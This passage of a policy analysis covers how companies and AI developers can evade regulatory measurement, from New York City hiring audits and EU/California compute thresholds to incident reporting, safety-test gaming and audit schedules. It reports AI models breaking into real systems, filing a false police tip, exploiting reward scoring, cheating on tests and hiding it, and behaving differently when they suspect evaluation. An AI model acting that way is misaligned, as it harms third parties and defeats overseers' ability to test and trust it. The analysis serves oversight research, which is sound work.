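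The best evidence of evasion is the auditors' account of clients who withheld their results. Withholding them could be rational, because one continuing violation would cost at most $547,500 a year and a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more. But the account comes from interviews, and auditors profit when more employers believe they need an audit.

Employers' own statements also show confusion about whether the law applies. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer saying its tool was not covered. Others told applicants that they did not rely solely on such tools, which is not enough to exempt them. When the researchers wrote to employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them, and some or all of them may have been right. One said it had stopped using its tools for jobs in New York City. This takes the employer out of the count, but it also removes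 the risk that the law addresses, unless the people now choosing candidates are more biased than the software was.

Cost and delay are plausible explanations for missing reports in late 2023, when the law was about four months old and few firms offered audits. They are less convincing for a large employer that still has no report in 2026. Weak enforcement is compatible with every explanation, since it reduces the risk of evading the law and leaves confusion uncorrected. The evidence does not show which one accounts for most of the missing reports.

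The city could learn more from the auditors than from the employers' websites. If each auditor had to tell the department which tools it had audited and for whom, the department could compare that list with the published reports. The comparison would show which employers had commissioned an audit but not published a report. It would not identify employers that had never commissioned an audit.

### Monitoring without seeing anyone's race

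Missing data on applicants' race and sex is an even bigger problem in Europe. The EU's AI Act classes hiring software as high-risk and requires providers to monitor it after release, but data protection law generally stops hiring companies from processing applicants' ethnicity or sexual orientation. *Co-designing for Compliance* (He, Baranowska and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to calculate fairness figures without any company seeing that information.

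After candidates learn the result of their application, the hiring platform sends them to a page run by an independent third party, where they may state their ethnicity or other traits. Suppose the third party codes one candidate's group as 3 and draws the random number 58. It sends 61 to the platform, keeps −58 and deletes the original code. Neither party can work out the group from its number alone. Together they can run an encrypted calculation that adds the two numbers and combines the result with the platform's record of who advanced, but releases only totals for each group. Candidates who decline get a dummy code, so the platform cannot tell who answered.

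The researchers tested this on almost 1.8 million applications to the Spanish job site InfoJobs from the first half of 2024. The whole process took about 46 minutes, which suggests that computing power is no obstacle to regular monitoring. The test was easier than the real task because it used age and gender, which candidates had already given the site, and because InfoJobs itself acted as the third party.

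Voluntary answers may also be unrepresentative if rejected candidates or members of some minorities are less willing to respond. *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (2026) examines how people's acceptance of such a system depends on its design.

The system can report two averages, one weighted by the number of applicants and one that counts every employer or job equally. For employers A and B above, the gap between men and women is 4 percentage points by the first method and 10 by the second, so the second makes bias at a small employer easier to detect when a large employer is neutral. Both averages would still be zero for two equally large employers with 20-point gaps in opposite directions. Detecting those gaps requires looking at the separate results, which the InfoJobs dashboard shows down to individual job offers.

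He and colleagues assume that the platform and the third party follow the protocol and do not collude, although either may try to learn what it can from the data it receives. Their privacy guarantee therefore limits what each party can learn but does not prevent false reporting. If employer A relabelled ten rejected women as selected, its ratio would rise from 0.60 to 0.80, and the encryption would not expose the change. The third party could catch some of this by asking candidates whether they had advanced, since it is already in contact with them. But the platform decides whom to send to the third party, so it could leave people out, and detecting that would require a separate list of everyone who applied.

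## Rules for general-purpose AI models: size thresholds, incident reports and safety tests

For general-purpose AI models, lawmakers mostly use a number, such as the amount of computing used in training, instead of the kind of judgement that New York City leaves to employers. A number is harder to dispute than a definition, but under each of the laws below, the company calculates that number itself.

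### Training compute

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The model's provider must then evaluate it, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. The threshold is ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, in California's SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

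These laws use size to decide which companies must follow procedures, because lawmakers expect the largest models to be the most dangerous, but none of the laws sets a limit on harm.

The developer works out the figure. Guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025 accept two methods. One starts from the chips, multiplying their number by the running time, their top speed and the share of that speed they reached. The other starts from the model, and for the most common design it is roughly:

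training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, 10% below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Under the Act's recitals, the total also includes operations used for fine-tuning and for generating artificial training data. If the developer uses another 2 × 10²⁴ operations for further training before release, the total rises to 1.1 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold.

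The guidelines accept an estimate that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%. A developer whose true figure is 1.1 × 10²⁵ could therefore report 9 × 10²⁴ in good faith. That tolerance is sensible for a quantity nobody measures exactly, but near the threshold it lets the developer choose whether to report a figure above or below it.

An outsider can use the formula only if the developer publishes both inputs, and the leading developers generally publish neither. The Commission can demand information, but it may not be able to detect a wrong answer. Enforcement started on 2 August 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter to EU leaders whose signatories complain that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations.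 They want the EU to build the capacity to verify compute and test results.

Under the European guidelines, a developer gains little by renaming a model, because everything it does after the first large training run counts as part of the same model's life. It gains more by having another company modify the model, since that company becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification takes more than a third of the original compute. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the other company could add almost 10²⁵, nearly as much as the size threshold itself, without becoming a provider. The one-third rule spares thousands of small firms that make minor adjustments. But compute is a poor guide to how much a modification matters, since removing a model's safeguards can take a tiny fraction of the compute used to build it.

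A developer can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one (distillation). The recitals count the computing that generates those outputs but do not mention the computing that trained the large model. So a developer could keep its largest model in-house and sell a distilled one that falls below the threshold. Since the small model is usually less capable, this may reduce the risk to customers, but not the risk from using the large model inside the company. California's definition is better here because it covers anyone who has trained a model above 10²⁶ operations, whether or not they sell it.

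Training compute also leaves out the computing a model uses when it answers. Many recent models give better answers when they work on a problem for longer, which does not increase their training compute. The AI Act allows for such gaps by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as its reach among businesses. A provider above the threshold may also argue that its model does not pose such a risk.

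### Revenue

California and New York impose most of their duties only on "large" developers. These are companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

Revenue is easier to verify than compute because auditors already check it and publicly traded companies must publish it, though private companies need not. Developers still have some room to change how their revenue is counted. Suppose customers pay $600 million for a developer's model through a cloud company, which keeps $150 million. If the developer counts as the seller, its revenue is $600 million and it is classed as large. If the cloud company counts as the seller and the developer only as its supplier, the developer's revenue is $450 million, which is too low for it to be classed as large.

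Counting affiliates' sales together stops a developer from getting under the threshold by moving sales to a sister company. But a laboratory funded by investors could train one of the world's most capable models and still fall under the threshold because it sells almost nothing. In California, such a laboratory must still report critical safety incidents, but the law's fines of up to $1 million per violation apply only to large developers.

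### Monthly users

The EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms and search engines, puts its heaviest duties on services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. It applies to some AI products and has produced more open disputes over counting than the newer AI laws.

Each service publishes its own count of monthly users every six months. A user is anyone who saw content on the service at least once in the month, with or without an account, so the company must estimate how many people made the visits it recorded. One person with a phone and a laptop may look like two, and some visitors are bots. Web-traffic firms can make rough independent estimates. The Commission can ask how the company reached its figure and can designate a service based on other information.

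The argument is usually about which users to count. The fashion retailer Zalando sells its own stock alongside goods from outside sellers, and the Act covers only the second activity. Zalando had 83 million monthly users but argued that only about 30 million should count, based on the outside sellers' share of its sales. The EU's General Court rejected this argument in September 2025, ruling that the Commission was entitled to count all the users because Zalando could not tell which of them had seen the outside sellers' goods. Zalando said it would appeal. The ruling gives companies a reason to keep better records, because doubts about the count that they could have resolved will be decided against them.

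The messaging app Telegram said in February 2024 that it had 41 million users in the EU. That August it said only that it had "significantly fewer" than 45 million, and the Financial Times reported that the Commission was examining whether it had understated the number. Telegram counts users of features such as public channels and leaves out private messaging, which the platform rules do not cover. OpenAI similarly publishes a user figure for ChatGPT's search feature, not for ChatGPT as a whole. That figure was about 41 million for the six months to March 2025 and about 120 million for the six months to September. A company that can define the boundaries of its features therefore has some influence over its reported size.

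A designated service leaves the list only after a full year below 45 million users. This rule is stricter than the default limit for colleges, where one good year restarts the count.

### Which incidents count

After a company comes under these laws, it has to report certain harmful events. Article 73 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as hiring software. It requires reports of "serious incidents", which the Act defines as malfunctions that lead, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

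- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

According to the European Parliament's timeline, the 2026 amendments postponed the rules for the main list of high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, so Article 73 will apply to few systems before then.

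General-purpose models with systemic risk come under Article 55, which requires reports "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which most of the leading developers have signed, turns this into a number of days. SB 53 uses a narrower definition. A "critical safety incident" in California is one of these:

- a theft of or tampering with a model's weights (its trained parameters), or a loss of control over the model, that causes death or injury;
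- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage;
- a model's use of deception to escape its developer's controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

| Rule | Deadline | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | When the provider, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident |
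| AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice (general-purpose models) | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | When the provider becomes aware that its model was involved |
| SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | When the developer discovers the incident, or the imminent risk |

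Article 73 also requires a report as soon as the provider establishes a likely causal link, so its 15 days are a maximum.

These definitions have already caused disagreement. In 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI filed a serious incident report in Europe. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the Act required a report in this case but may not in future ones. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that a report was required even in this case. The text allows both readings. A break-in that injures nobody and destroys nothing does not fit easily into a list of deaths, disruptions and serious harms. The code of practice names cybersecurity breaches, but it binds only its signatories.

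Many revealing events fall outside the definitions. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described four kinds of unintended behaviour by its Claude models on real websites. The models ran commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, accessed data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on what they could fetch. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House, and judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

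In the best-known case, Anthropic told its Claude Haiku 4.5 model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. The model submitted a tip saying it recalled seeing someone matching the description near the scene, although the site gave no description. The instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the police system marked the tip as spam and nobody investigated it. Nobody died or was hurt, so SB 53 would not have required a report.

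### When the clock starts

The false tip shows what a deadline can miss when it starts at discovery. Bot Mutiny gives these dates, but the last is uncertain because TechCrunch and the BBC say 7 October and Anthropic says 8 October.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | The model submits the tip | 0 |
| 28 September | Anthropic discovers it | 72 |
| 7 or 8 October | Anthropic tells the police | 81 or 82 |

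If California's 15-day rule had covered the case, Anthropic would have met the deadline with at least five days to spare. The police still called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", and nearly nine-tenths of it came before the 15-day period would have started.

Colleges that used forbearance postponed the default itself, but an AI company doesn't need to postpone an incident, because the 15-day reporting deadline starts only when the company notices it. Suppose one company checks its models' activity every hour, another checks a sample every three months, and both have an incident on 1 January. The first finds it that day and must report by 16 January. The second finds it on 1 April and complies if it reports by 16 April. If the second company's sample misses the incident, it never has to report it.

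SB 53 does not define "discovering", so if an automated monitor flags an event weeks before an employee reads the alert, a company could argue that the reporting period starts only when the employee reads it. Under the code of practice, the period starts when the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement, so a slow investigation can also delay reporting. Federal crash reporting avoids part of this problem by starting the period when a company receives notice from any source, even if the notice is unverified.

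If the deadline ran from the event instead, a company that found a three-month-old incident would already be in breach and would have a reason to hide it. A better rule would keep the deadline running from discovery but require the company to report the dates of the event and of the first alert or complaint. The regulator could then see which companies are slow to notice incidents, and could penalise long delays where a company had not done the monitoring it promised.

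### Why careful companies report more

The number of incidents a company reports depends on how many happen and on how hard it looks:

expected reports = incidents × share of activity reviewed × share of reviewed incidents that reviewers recognise

Suppose two companies' models each produce 100 million session transcripts a year, 20 of which contain a serious incident. Reviewers at both companies recognise 90% of the incidents they see. The first company reviews every transcript and reports 18 incidents, while the second reviews a random 5% and reports about one. Ranking the companies by reported incidents would make the first look roughly 20 times as dangerous, only because it reviewed more transcripts.

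Dividing by the number of transcripts reviewed corrects this, since both companies then have 18 incidents per 100 million transcripts. This works only if the sample is random. Otherwise, a company could look good by reviewing only its safest activity, or look bad because it concentrated on its riskiest activity, where it ought to look first. The regulator would also need to know how many incidents the reviewers miss, which a company can measure by planting known examples among the transcripts.

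Anthropic's searches show how much the number of reported incidents depends on how thoroughly a developer looks for them. In July, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and reported three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this scan missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Staff found the set in August while collecting material for METR, an outside evaluator. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

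That last result is mildly reassuring. If the wider search detected only half of all incidents, it would have had a one-in-sixteen chance of finding all four known ones. But at a 70% detection rate the chance would have been about one in four, so the search could have missed a few other incidents. The result is also weaker evidence because the staff who designed the search already knew about those four.

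Before the summer, Anthropic monitored its tests much less closely. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company monitored some high-risk tests, a few of them in real time, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Under a rule that penalised companies for each reported incident, the old arrangement would have saved Anthropic both staff time and penalties.

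Publicity can discourage companies from disclosing incidents, just as a penalty can. A Google model guessed its way into the websites of three real companies during a test in May, according to a report that Bot Mutiny summarises, and Google disclosed this only after the Wall Street Journal approached it. Google says that the model stopped each time. Uuk writes that the European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they have had and how their safety practices have changed. The Commission will learn little from the number of incidents unless it also asks how much activity each company reviewed, and requests both figures from companies that have reported nothing.

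Outside reviewers could check how a company searches for incidents as well as what it finds, but they need access. In October, three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which covers Anthropic's assessment of the risk from its own models. They say that they worked solely from Anthropic's report and that the company could veto publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR says that its own conclusions did not change. Reviewers who see only a report can find weak arguments in it but not incidents that it left out. Still, the January incident was discovered because Anthropic was preparing files for METR, so the prospect of an outside check had already made the incident count more accurate.

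### Choosing the best test result

Safety tests are meant to give warning before something goes wrong and has to be reported as an incident. None of these AI laws sets a pass mark, but the AI Act requires providers of the largest models to evaluate them, and SB 53 requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use to judge whether a model is dangerous. A test result can therefore determine whether a company releases a model, even though the company chose both the test and the threshold. *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) points out that the companies that build and sell AI are also prominent in designing and promoting its tests, and use the results in marketing and in arguments over regulation.

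The simplest way to improve a score is to take the test several times. Suppose a regulator required models to refuse at least 92% of 400 harmful requests. A developer's model has a true refusal rate of 90%, so it ought to fail. The developer makes several versions that are no better or worse, tests each on a new set of requests, and submits the best result.

| Versions tested | Chance that at least one passes |
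|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 42% |
| 10 | 66% |
| 25 | 93% |

Picking the version with the luckiest score does not make any version safer, just as a small college programme can pass the earnings test in a good year without improving. Testing many versions is a normal part of development, so a regulator should not forbid it. The regulator could instead ask for every result, or have the developer name the final version first and then test it once on new questions.

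*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. Chatbot Arena is a public site that ranks models by asking people to vote for the better of two answers. Its operators disputed parts of the analysis. Only publicity depended on that ranking, so a legal pass mark would give developers a stronger reason to test many versions privately.

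### Questions seen in training

A model can also score well on a test because the questions were in its training data. Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, where many tests and their answers are published. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 disclosed that several standard tests had accidentally got into the training data, and researchers found the same problem with Meta's Llama 2, according to Issues in Science and Technology.

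Suppose a test has 200 questions and 40 of them were in the training data. The model answers all 40 correctly, along with 96 of the other 160. It scores 136 out of 200, or 68%, but only 60% on the questions that were not in the training data. Anyone who knows which 40 questions were can calculate the right figure, but normally only the developer can find out, because it holds the data.

Testers respond by keeping questions secret and replacing them often. This helps, but it makes the test harder for outsiders to criticise, and questions may still leak if testers send them to a model running on the developer's own computers. Even an honest developer who trains a model on similar questions, as schools drill pupils before an exam, may produce a model that is better at the test but little better at anything else.

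### Models that respond to being tested

An AI model may behave differently because somebody is testing it, even if nobody at the company intended it to. In the college cases, by contrast, the changes came from people who had read the Education Department's rule on loan defaults.

Developers train a model by scoring its attempts and adjusting it towards those that score well. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on one model after seeing it exploit the scoring. One of the rewards was for honesty, and the model earned it by adding many disclaimers. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed exercises that allowed cheating. In later simulations the model attacked outside systems and tampered with its own scoring. Anthropic's production models did not go as far in the same simulations.

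Cheating also occurs in tests of finished models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave five leading models cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. A model's score on such a test may therefore overstate what it can do without cheating.

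Most current AI models have parameters that stay fixed during a test and change only when a developer trains the model again, so Issues in Science and Technology goes too far when it argues that models absorb the lessons of a test while taking it. A fixed model can still pick up clues that it is being tested and act on them, as Volkswagen's cars did. Unlike those cars, a model can acquire this ability as a by-product of becoming more capable. If its developer never meant it to, "evasion" is an odd word for the result, but the score still misleads the regulator.

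AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) finds that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

The figure shows that the question of whether it was being tested came up almost every time, so nobody can assume that this model mistakes a test for ordinary work. It does not show that the model concluded it was in a test or behaved differently as a result. The figure also comes from a single test of an unreleased version, with no comparison to ordinary use. Without that comparison, it is unclear how well the question distinguishes tests from work, since it would be a very good sign of a test if it came up in 4% of real jobs but would hardly help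 if it came up in 90%.

How much a model's ability to recognise tests distorts their results depends on how the model behaves when it suspects one. For example, a model might misbehave in 1% of runs when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspected a test in 96% of test runs and 10% of real ones, testers would measure misbehaviour in 0.04% of runs, while customers would experience it in 0.9%, more than twenty times as often. If suspicion didn't change its behaviour, both rates would be 1% and the test would be accurate.

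Anthropic has come closer to measuring how awareness of a test affects a model's behaviour. Its investigators use tools that read the model's internal state, and a second model scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for signs that this awareness shaped a choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company does not report whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

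A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual, or it may behave recklessly because it thinks the victims are imaginary. AISI saw the second pattern in July 2026, when Claude Mythos 5 tried during a cybersecurity test to plant malicious code in the software of real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model believes that nothing is real.

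A regulator should therefore give failed tests more weight than passed ones. A failure is evidence of a problem even if the model suspected a test, because it may wrongly suspect one in real use. A pass is weaker evidence the more often the model suspects it is being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about newer models, which behave better than Mythos 5. Either better training or better recognition of tests could explain the improvement, and scores alone cannot show which. Testers could learn more by giving a model the same task in more and less realistic settings, and by comparing its test results with incidents in real use, which would serve as the second measure.

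### New versions

A college programme's graduates this year resemble last year's, so a late result still describes roughly the same programme. AI developers replace their models within months, so an annual audit like New York City's could easily describe a model that nobody uses any more. On 20 October, METR published its review of Anthropic's August risk report, which centred on Mythos 5 and one other model. By 12 November, cheema was already criticising the published safety assessment of Mythos 5.2.

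A new model can also make an existing rule outdated even if nobody adopts the model. In *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) used records of 13 language models bargaining, trading and persuading one another in 1,320 set-ups. They calculated which models two parties would choose to act for them and which market rules a regulator would choose for the fairest or most efficient result. They then repeated the calculation with one more model available, and did this more than 50,000 times. After 43% to 53% of these releases, the regulator's earlier rules were no longer the best choice.

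In one example, Alice and Bob start with almost equal payoffs, 0.49 and 0.50. Alice releases a new model that would give her an unfair advantage under the existing rules, so the regulator changes the rules. Nobody uses the new model under the new rules, but Alice's payoff rises to 0.52 and Bob's falls to 0.46. When the models were bargaining and the regulator wanted fairness, such cases made up 25% of the releases that helped one party and hurt the other. Allowing the regulator to ban one model raised that share to about 41%.

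These calculations come from simulated two-party games about market rules, not safety tests, and don't show that any developer has done this. But they suggest that a regulator who checks a rule once, against the models then available, should not expect the result to hold for long.

### The case for thresholds and tests

Compute thresholds are easy to apply. A developer can calculate a model's training compute from a few numbers it already has, whereas testing directly whether the model is dangerous takes months of skilled work. Thresholds can also be applied early, because a developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will need before it starts. The AI Act requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. A college's default rate, by contrast, appears years after the borrowers have left. A threshold also lets a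 company tell in advance whether the law will apply to it, without needing lawyers to interpret a phrase like "dangerous model".

Errors near the threshold also do less harm here than in the college rules. A developer just over 10²⁵ operations has to write assessments, run tests and report incidents, while a college over the default limit can lose its income. These duties are a burden, but a company that can afford such a model would seldom find it worth crippling the product to avoid them. Developers would have more reason to evade the threshold if lawmakers attached heavier consequences to it.

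A similar argument supports testing. Tests can reveal a dangerous ability before it harms anyone outside the laboratory. Most of the faults described above make models look safer than they are, so a bad result still deserves attention. Incidents would provide more realistic evidence, but some of the harms these laws are meant to prevent would be too large for regulators to wait and learn from them.

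Size thresholds become less accurate as developers get more from the same compute, and safety tests become less accurate as models become familiar with them. Issues in Science and Technology proposes that every major testing scheme should expire unless somebody shows that it still measures what it was designed to measure. The size thresholds have a weaker safeguard, because they can be updated but stay in force until somebody acts. The Commission can change the EU's figure without a new law, and California's technology department must recommend updates to the state's definitions every year.

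## Audit schedules and sample rules tested against strategic reporting

A regulator that doubts a company's figures can audit them, but the company may know when the audit will come and how much evidence will satisfy the auditor. Researchers have few direct observations of how AI companies respond to different audit rules, so three studies from 2026 use simulations and mathematics instead.

### When the auditor flags a report

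Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulate a company that reports one figure in each of 12 rounds. The rounds represent six years of half-yearly reports, the interval that the EU's Digital Services Act sets for the largest platforms. The figure is a share between 0 and 1, which could be the proportion of user complaints that a platform settles within a day, and the company wants it to look high. In some rounds an auditor compares the report with the truth and flags it if:

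|reported − true| > ε + z√(p(1−p)/n)

Here p is the reported share, n is the number of cases behind it, and ε is any extra error the regulator chooses to tolerate. The square root is the standard error of the reported share, and z is the number of standard errors the auditor allows. The main simulations set ε to 0 and z to 1.96, so an honest company's sampling error would trigger a false alarm in about 5% of audits.

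Suppose the platform reports 0.50 when the truth is 0.45.

| Cases behind the report | Largest gap the auditor allows | Result for a gap of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.96 × √(0.25/1,000) = 0.031 | Flagged |
| 500 | 1.96 × √(0.25/500) = 0.044 | Flagged |
| 100 | 1.96 × √(0.25/100) = 0.098 | Passes |

The rule allows a bigger gap for a small sample because an honest company that looked at only 100 cases could easily be off by several points by chance. But a company that knows the true figure and deliberately reports on only 100 cases gets the same allowance. At p = 0.5, a five-point exaggeration passes whenever the report covers 384 cases or fewer. If the regulator also set ε to 0.05, the same exaggeration would pass with any number of cases.

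### Five reporting strategies and five audit policies

The simulated company follows one of these strategies:

- **Old figures:** it reports the figure from two rounds earlier.
- **Fixed exaggeration:** it adds five points every time.
- **Best of five:** it calculates the figure in five defensible ways and reports the highest.
- **Shrinking evidence:** when the true share is below 0.40, it adds five points and cuts the number of cases from 1,000 to 100.
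- **Honest when audited:** it adds five points except in rounds when it expects an audit.

The auditor follows one of these policies:

- **Single audit:** it checks only the sixth round.
- **Regular audits:** it checks every third round.
- **Announced random audits:** it draws four rounds at random and tells the company which they are.
- **Minimum sample:** it checks every third round and also flags any report on fewer than 500 cases.
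- **Escalation:** it checks the fifth and ninth rounds, but switches to checking every round once it has seen a gap of more than four points.

The table gives the average number of rounds before the auditor flags a report, over 30 runs. A run with no flag counts as 12 rounds.

| Strategy | Single | Regular | Announced random | Minimum sample | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old figures | 10.1 | 6.4 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 8.7 |
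| Fixed exaggeration | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Best of five | 5.7 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4.4 |
| Shrinking evidence | Never | Never | Never | 2.0 | Never |
| Honest when audited | Never | Never | Never | Never | Never |

The true share starts at 0.50 in most of these runs. For shrinking evidence it starts at 0.30, so that the company uses that strategy in every round.

Reporting old figures helps the company little here, because the true share drifts up and down at random, so an old figure is as likely to make the company look worse as better. It would help a company whose performance was steadily getting worse. This company delays only the reporting of its results, unlike the colleges, which postponed the defaults themselves.

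Escalation fails against shrinking evidence because the auditor judges each sample of 100 on its own. The auditor sees a five-point gap in the fifth round, becomes suspicious and checks every round from then on, but it excuses the same gap in all eight audits. If it combined four of those reports, it would have 400 cases and the gap would exceed the limit.

Burnat and Davidson also prove that an auditor who fixes the schedule in advance and relies only on this rule is always vulnerable to one of two evasions. A company that knows the schedule can exaggerate in any round the auditor skips, or shrink the sample if the auditor checks every round. The proof covers exaggerations between the limits for the largest and smallest samples, which are 0.031 and 0.098 in the example.

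### Secret schedules

A company that knows the schedule and is honest only when audited escapes detection under every policy in the table. Even the random policy fails, because the auditor announces which rounds it drew. Burnat and Davidson then kept the draw private and tested two strategies. In the first, the company exaggerated in every round, and in the second, it guessed which four rounds the auditor had drawn and was honest only in those. The auditor caught both versions in all 30 runs, after an average of 1.3 rounds for the first and 2.1 for the second.

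The result was close to certain from the start. A company that guesses four rounds escapes only if it picks exactly the auditor's four, and the chance of that is 1 in 495. A more cautious company would exaggerate less often, which the simulation did not test. The chance that four secret audits catch it is easy to calculate:

| Rounds in which the company exaggerates | Chance that it is caught |
|---|---|
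| 1 | 33% |
| 2 | 58% |
| 4 | 86% |
| 8 | 99.8% |

Secret audits therefore work well against routine exaggeration, but a company that exaggerates only in its one bad round avoids detection two times out of three. Whether a one-in-three chance of being caught deters the company depends on the penalty, which the simulation does not include.

The regulator can wait until the company has filed all its reports and then hold a public draw to choose which rounds to audit, so it does not have to keep the selection secret for years. This works for anything that leaves a record, provided the company has to keep the record unaltered, but not for something that had to be measured at the time, such as air pollution.

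The United States has published its schedule for some air pollution monitors for decades. Many fine-particle monitors run only every sixth day, and the Environmental Protection Agency posts the coming year's calendar on its website. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare particle pollution on monitored and unmonitored days. Pollution near these monitors was 1.6% lower on monitored days, about the same as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap was over 7% when a county's recent readings had come close to the legal limit and almost zero when its air had been good. There was no gap around monitors that ran every day, and the gap disappeared where a monitor on the six-day schedule closed.

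This is strong evidence, because little else follows a six-day cycle. Zou also found that on monitored days, cities were 10% more likely to issue air quality warnings, which ask residents to pollute less. This suggests that local governments were involved, though the satellite data cannot show who cut their emissions. Daily monitoring would remove the opportunity to time pollution around the schedule, but the agency's 1993 figures put its cost at about $41,000 a year per site, compared with $21,000 for monitoring every sixth day.

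The real gap was much smaller than the simulation suggests, probably because a factory loses money when it cuts production for a day, while changing a number in a report costs almost nothing. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers could also switch to more cautious settings for a day at little expense, so a predictable audit, such as the yearly one under New York City's Local Law 144, may be easier to prepare for than an air monitor.

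### Minimum samples and false alarms

In the simulation, only the minimum-sample rule catches shrinking evidence, and it does so at the first audit. Evidence can also shrink in real air monitoring. Mu, Rubin and Zou, in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether more than 1,300 US monitors tended to be switched off when local governments forecast bad air. They found clusters of monitors with this pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. One monitor in Jersey City took 33% fewer samples on days with a pollution alert.

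A minimum of 500 cases flags every honest company that has only 300, while the earnings test's exemption for programmes with fewer than 30 graduates lets bad programmes avoid the test. A regulator could avoid both problems by combining rounds, so that a company with 300 cases every half-year is judged once a year on 600. It could also look for a sudden fall. A company that has always had 300 cases is probably small, but one that drops from 1,000 to 100 while its sales stay the same should have to explain the drop. Burnat and Davidson likewise suggest looking at how the sample changes over time as well as its size.

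A minimum of 500 also leaves some room for exaggeration, since a company with exactly 500 cases can add four points without being flagged.

Honest companies with large samples face false alarms as well. When Burnat and Davidson simulated an honest company whose reports contained only ordinary sampling error, between 16.5% and 19.5% of runs with four audits produced at least one flag. A standard statistical correction, which allows a wider gap when there are more audits, reduced this to between 4% and 6.5%. But with the correction, regular audits took 4.2 rounds instead of 2.7 to catch a company that reported the best of five figures. The uncorrected rule may be better if a flag only leads to a closer look, but it flags too many honest companies if a flag leads to a fine.

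### Companies that can see the exact limit

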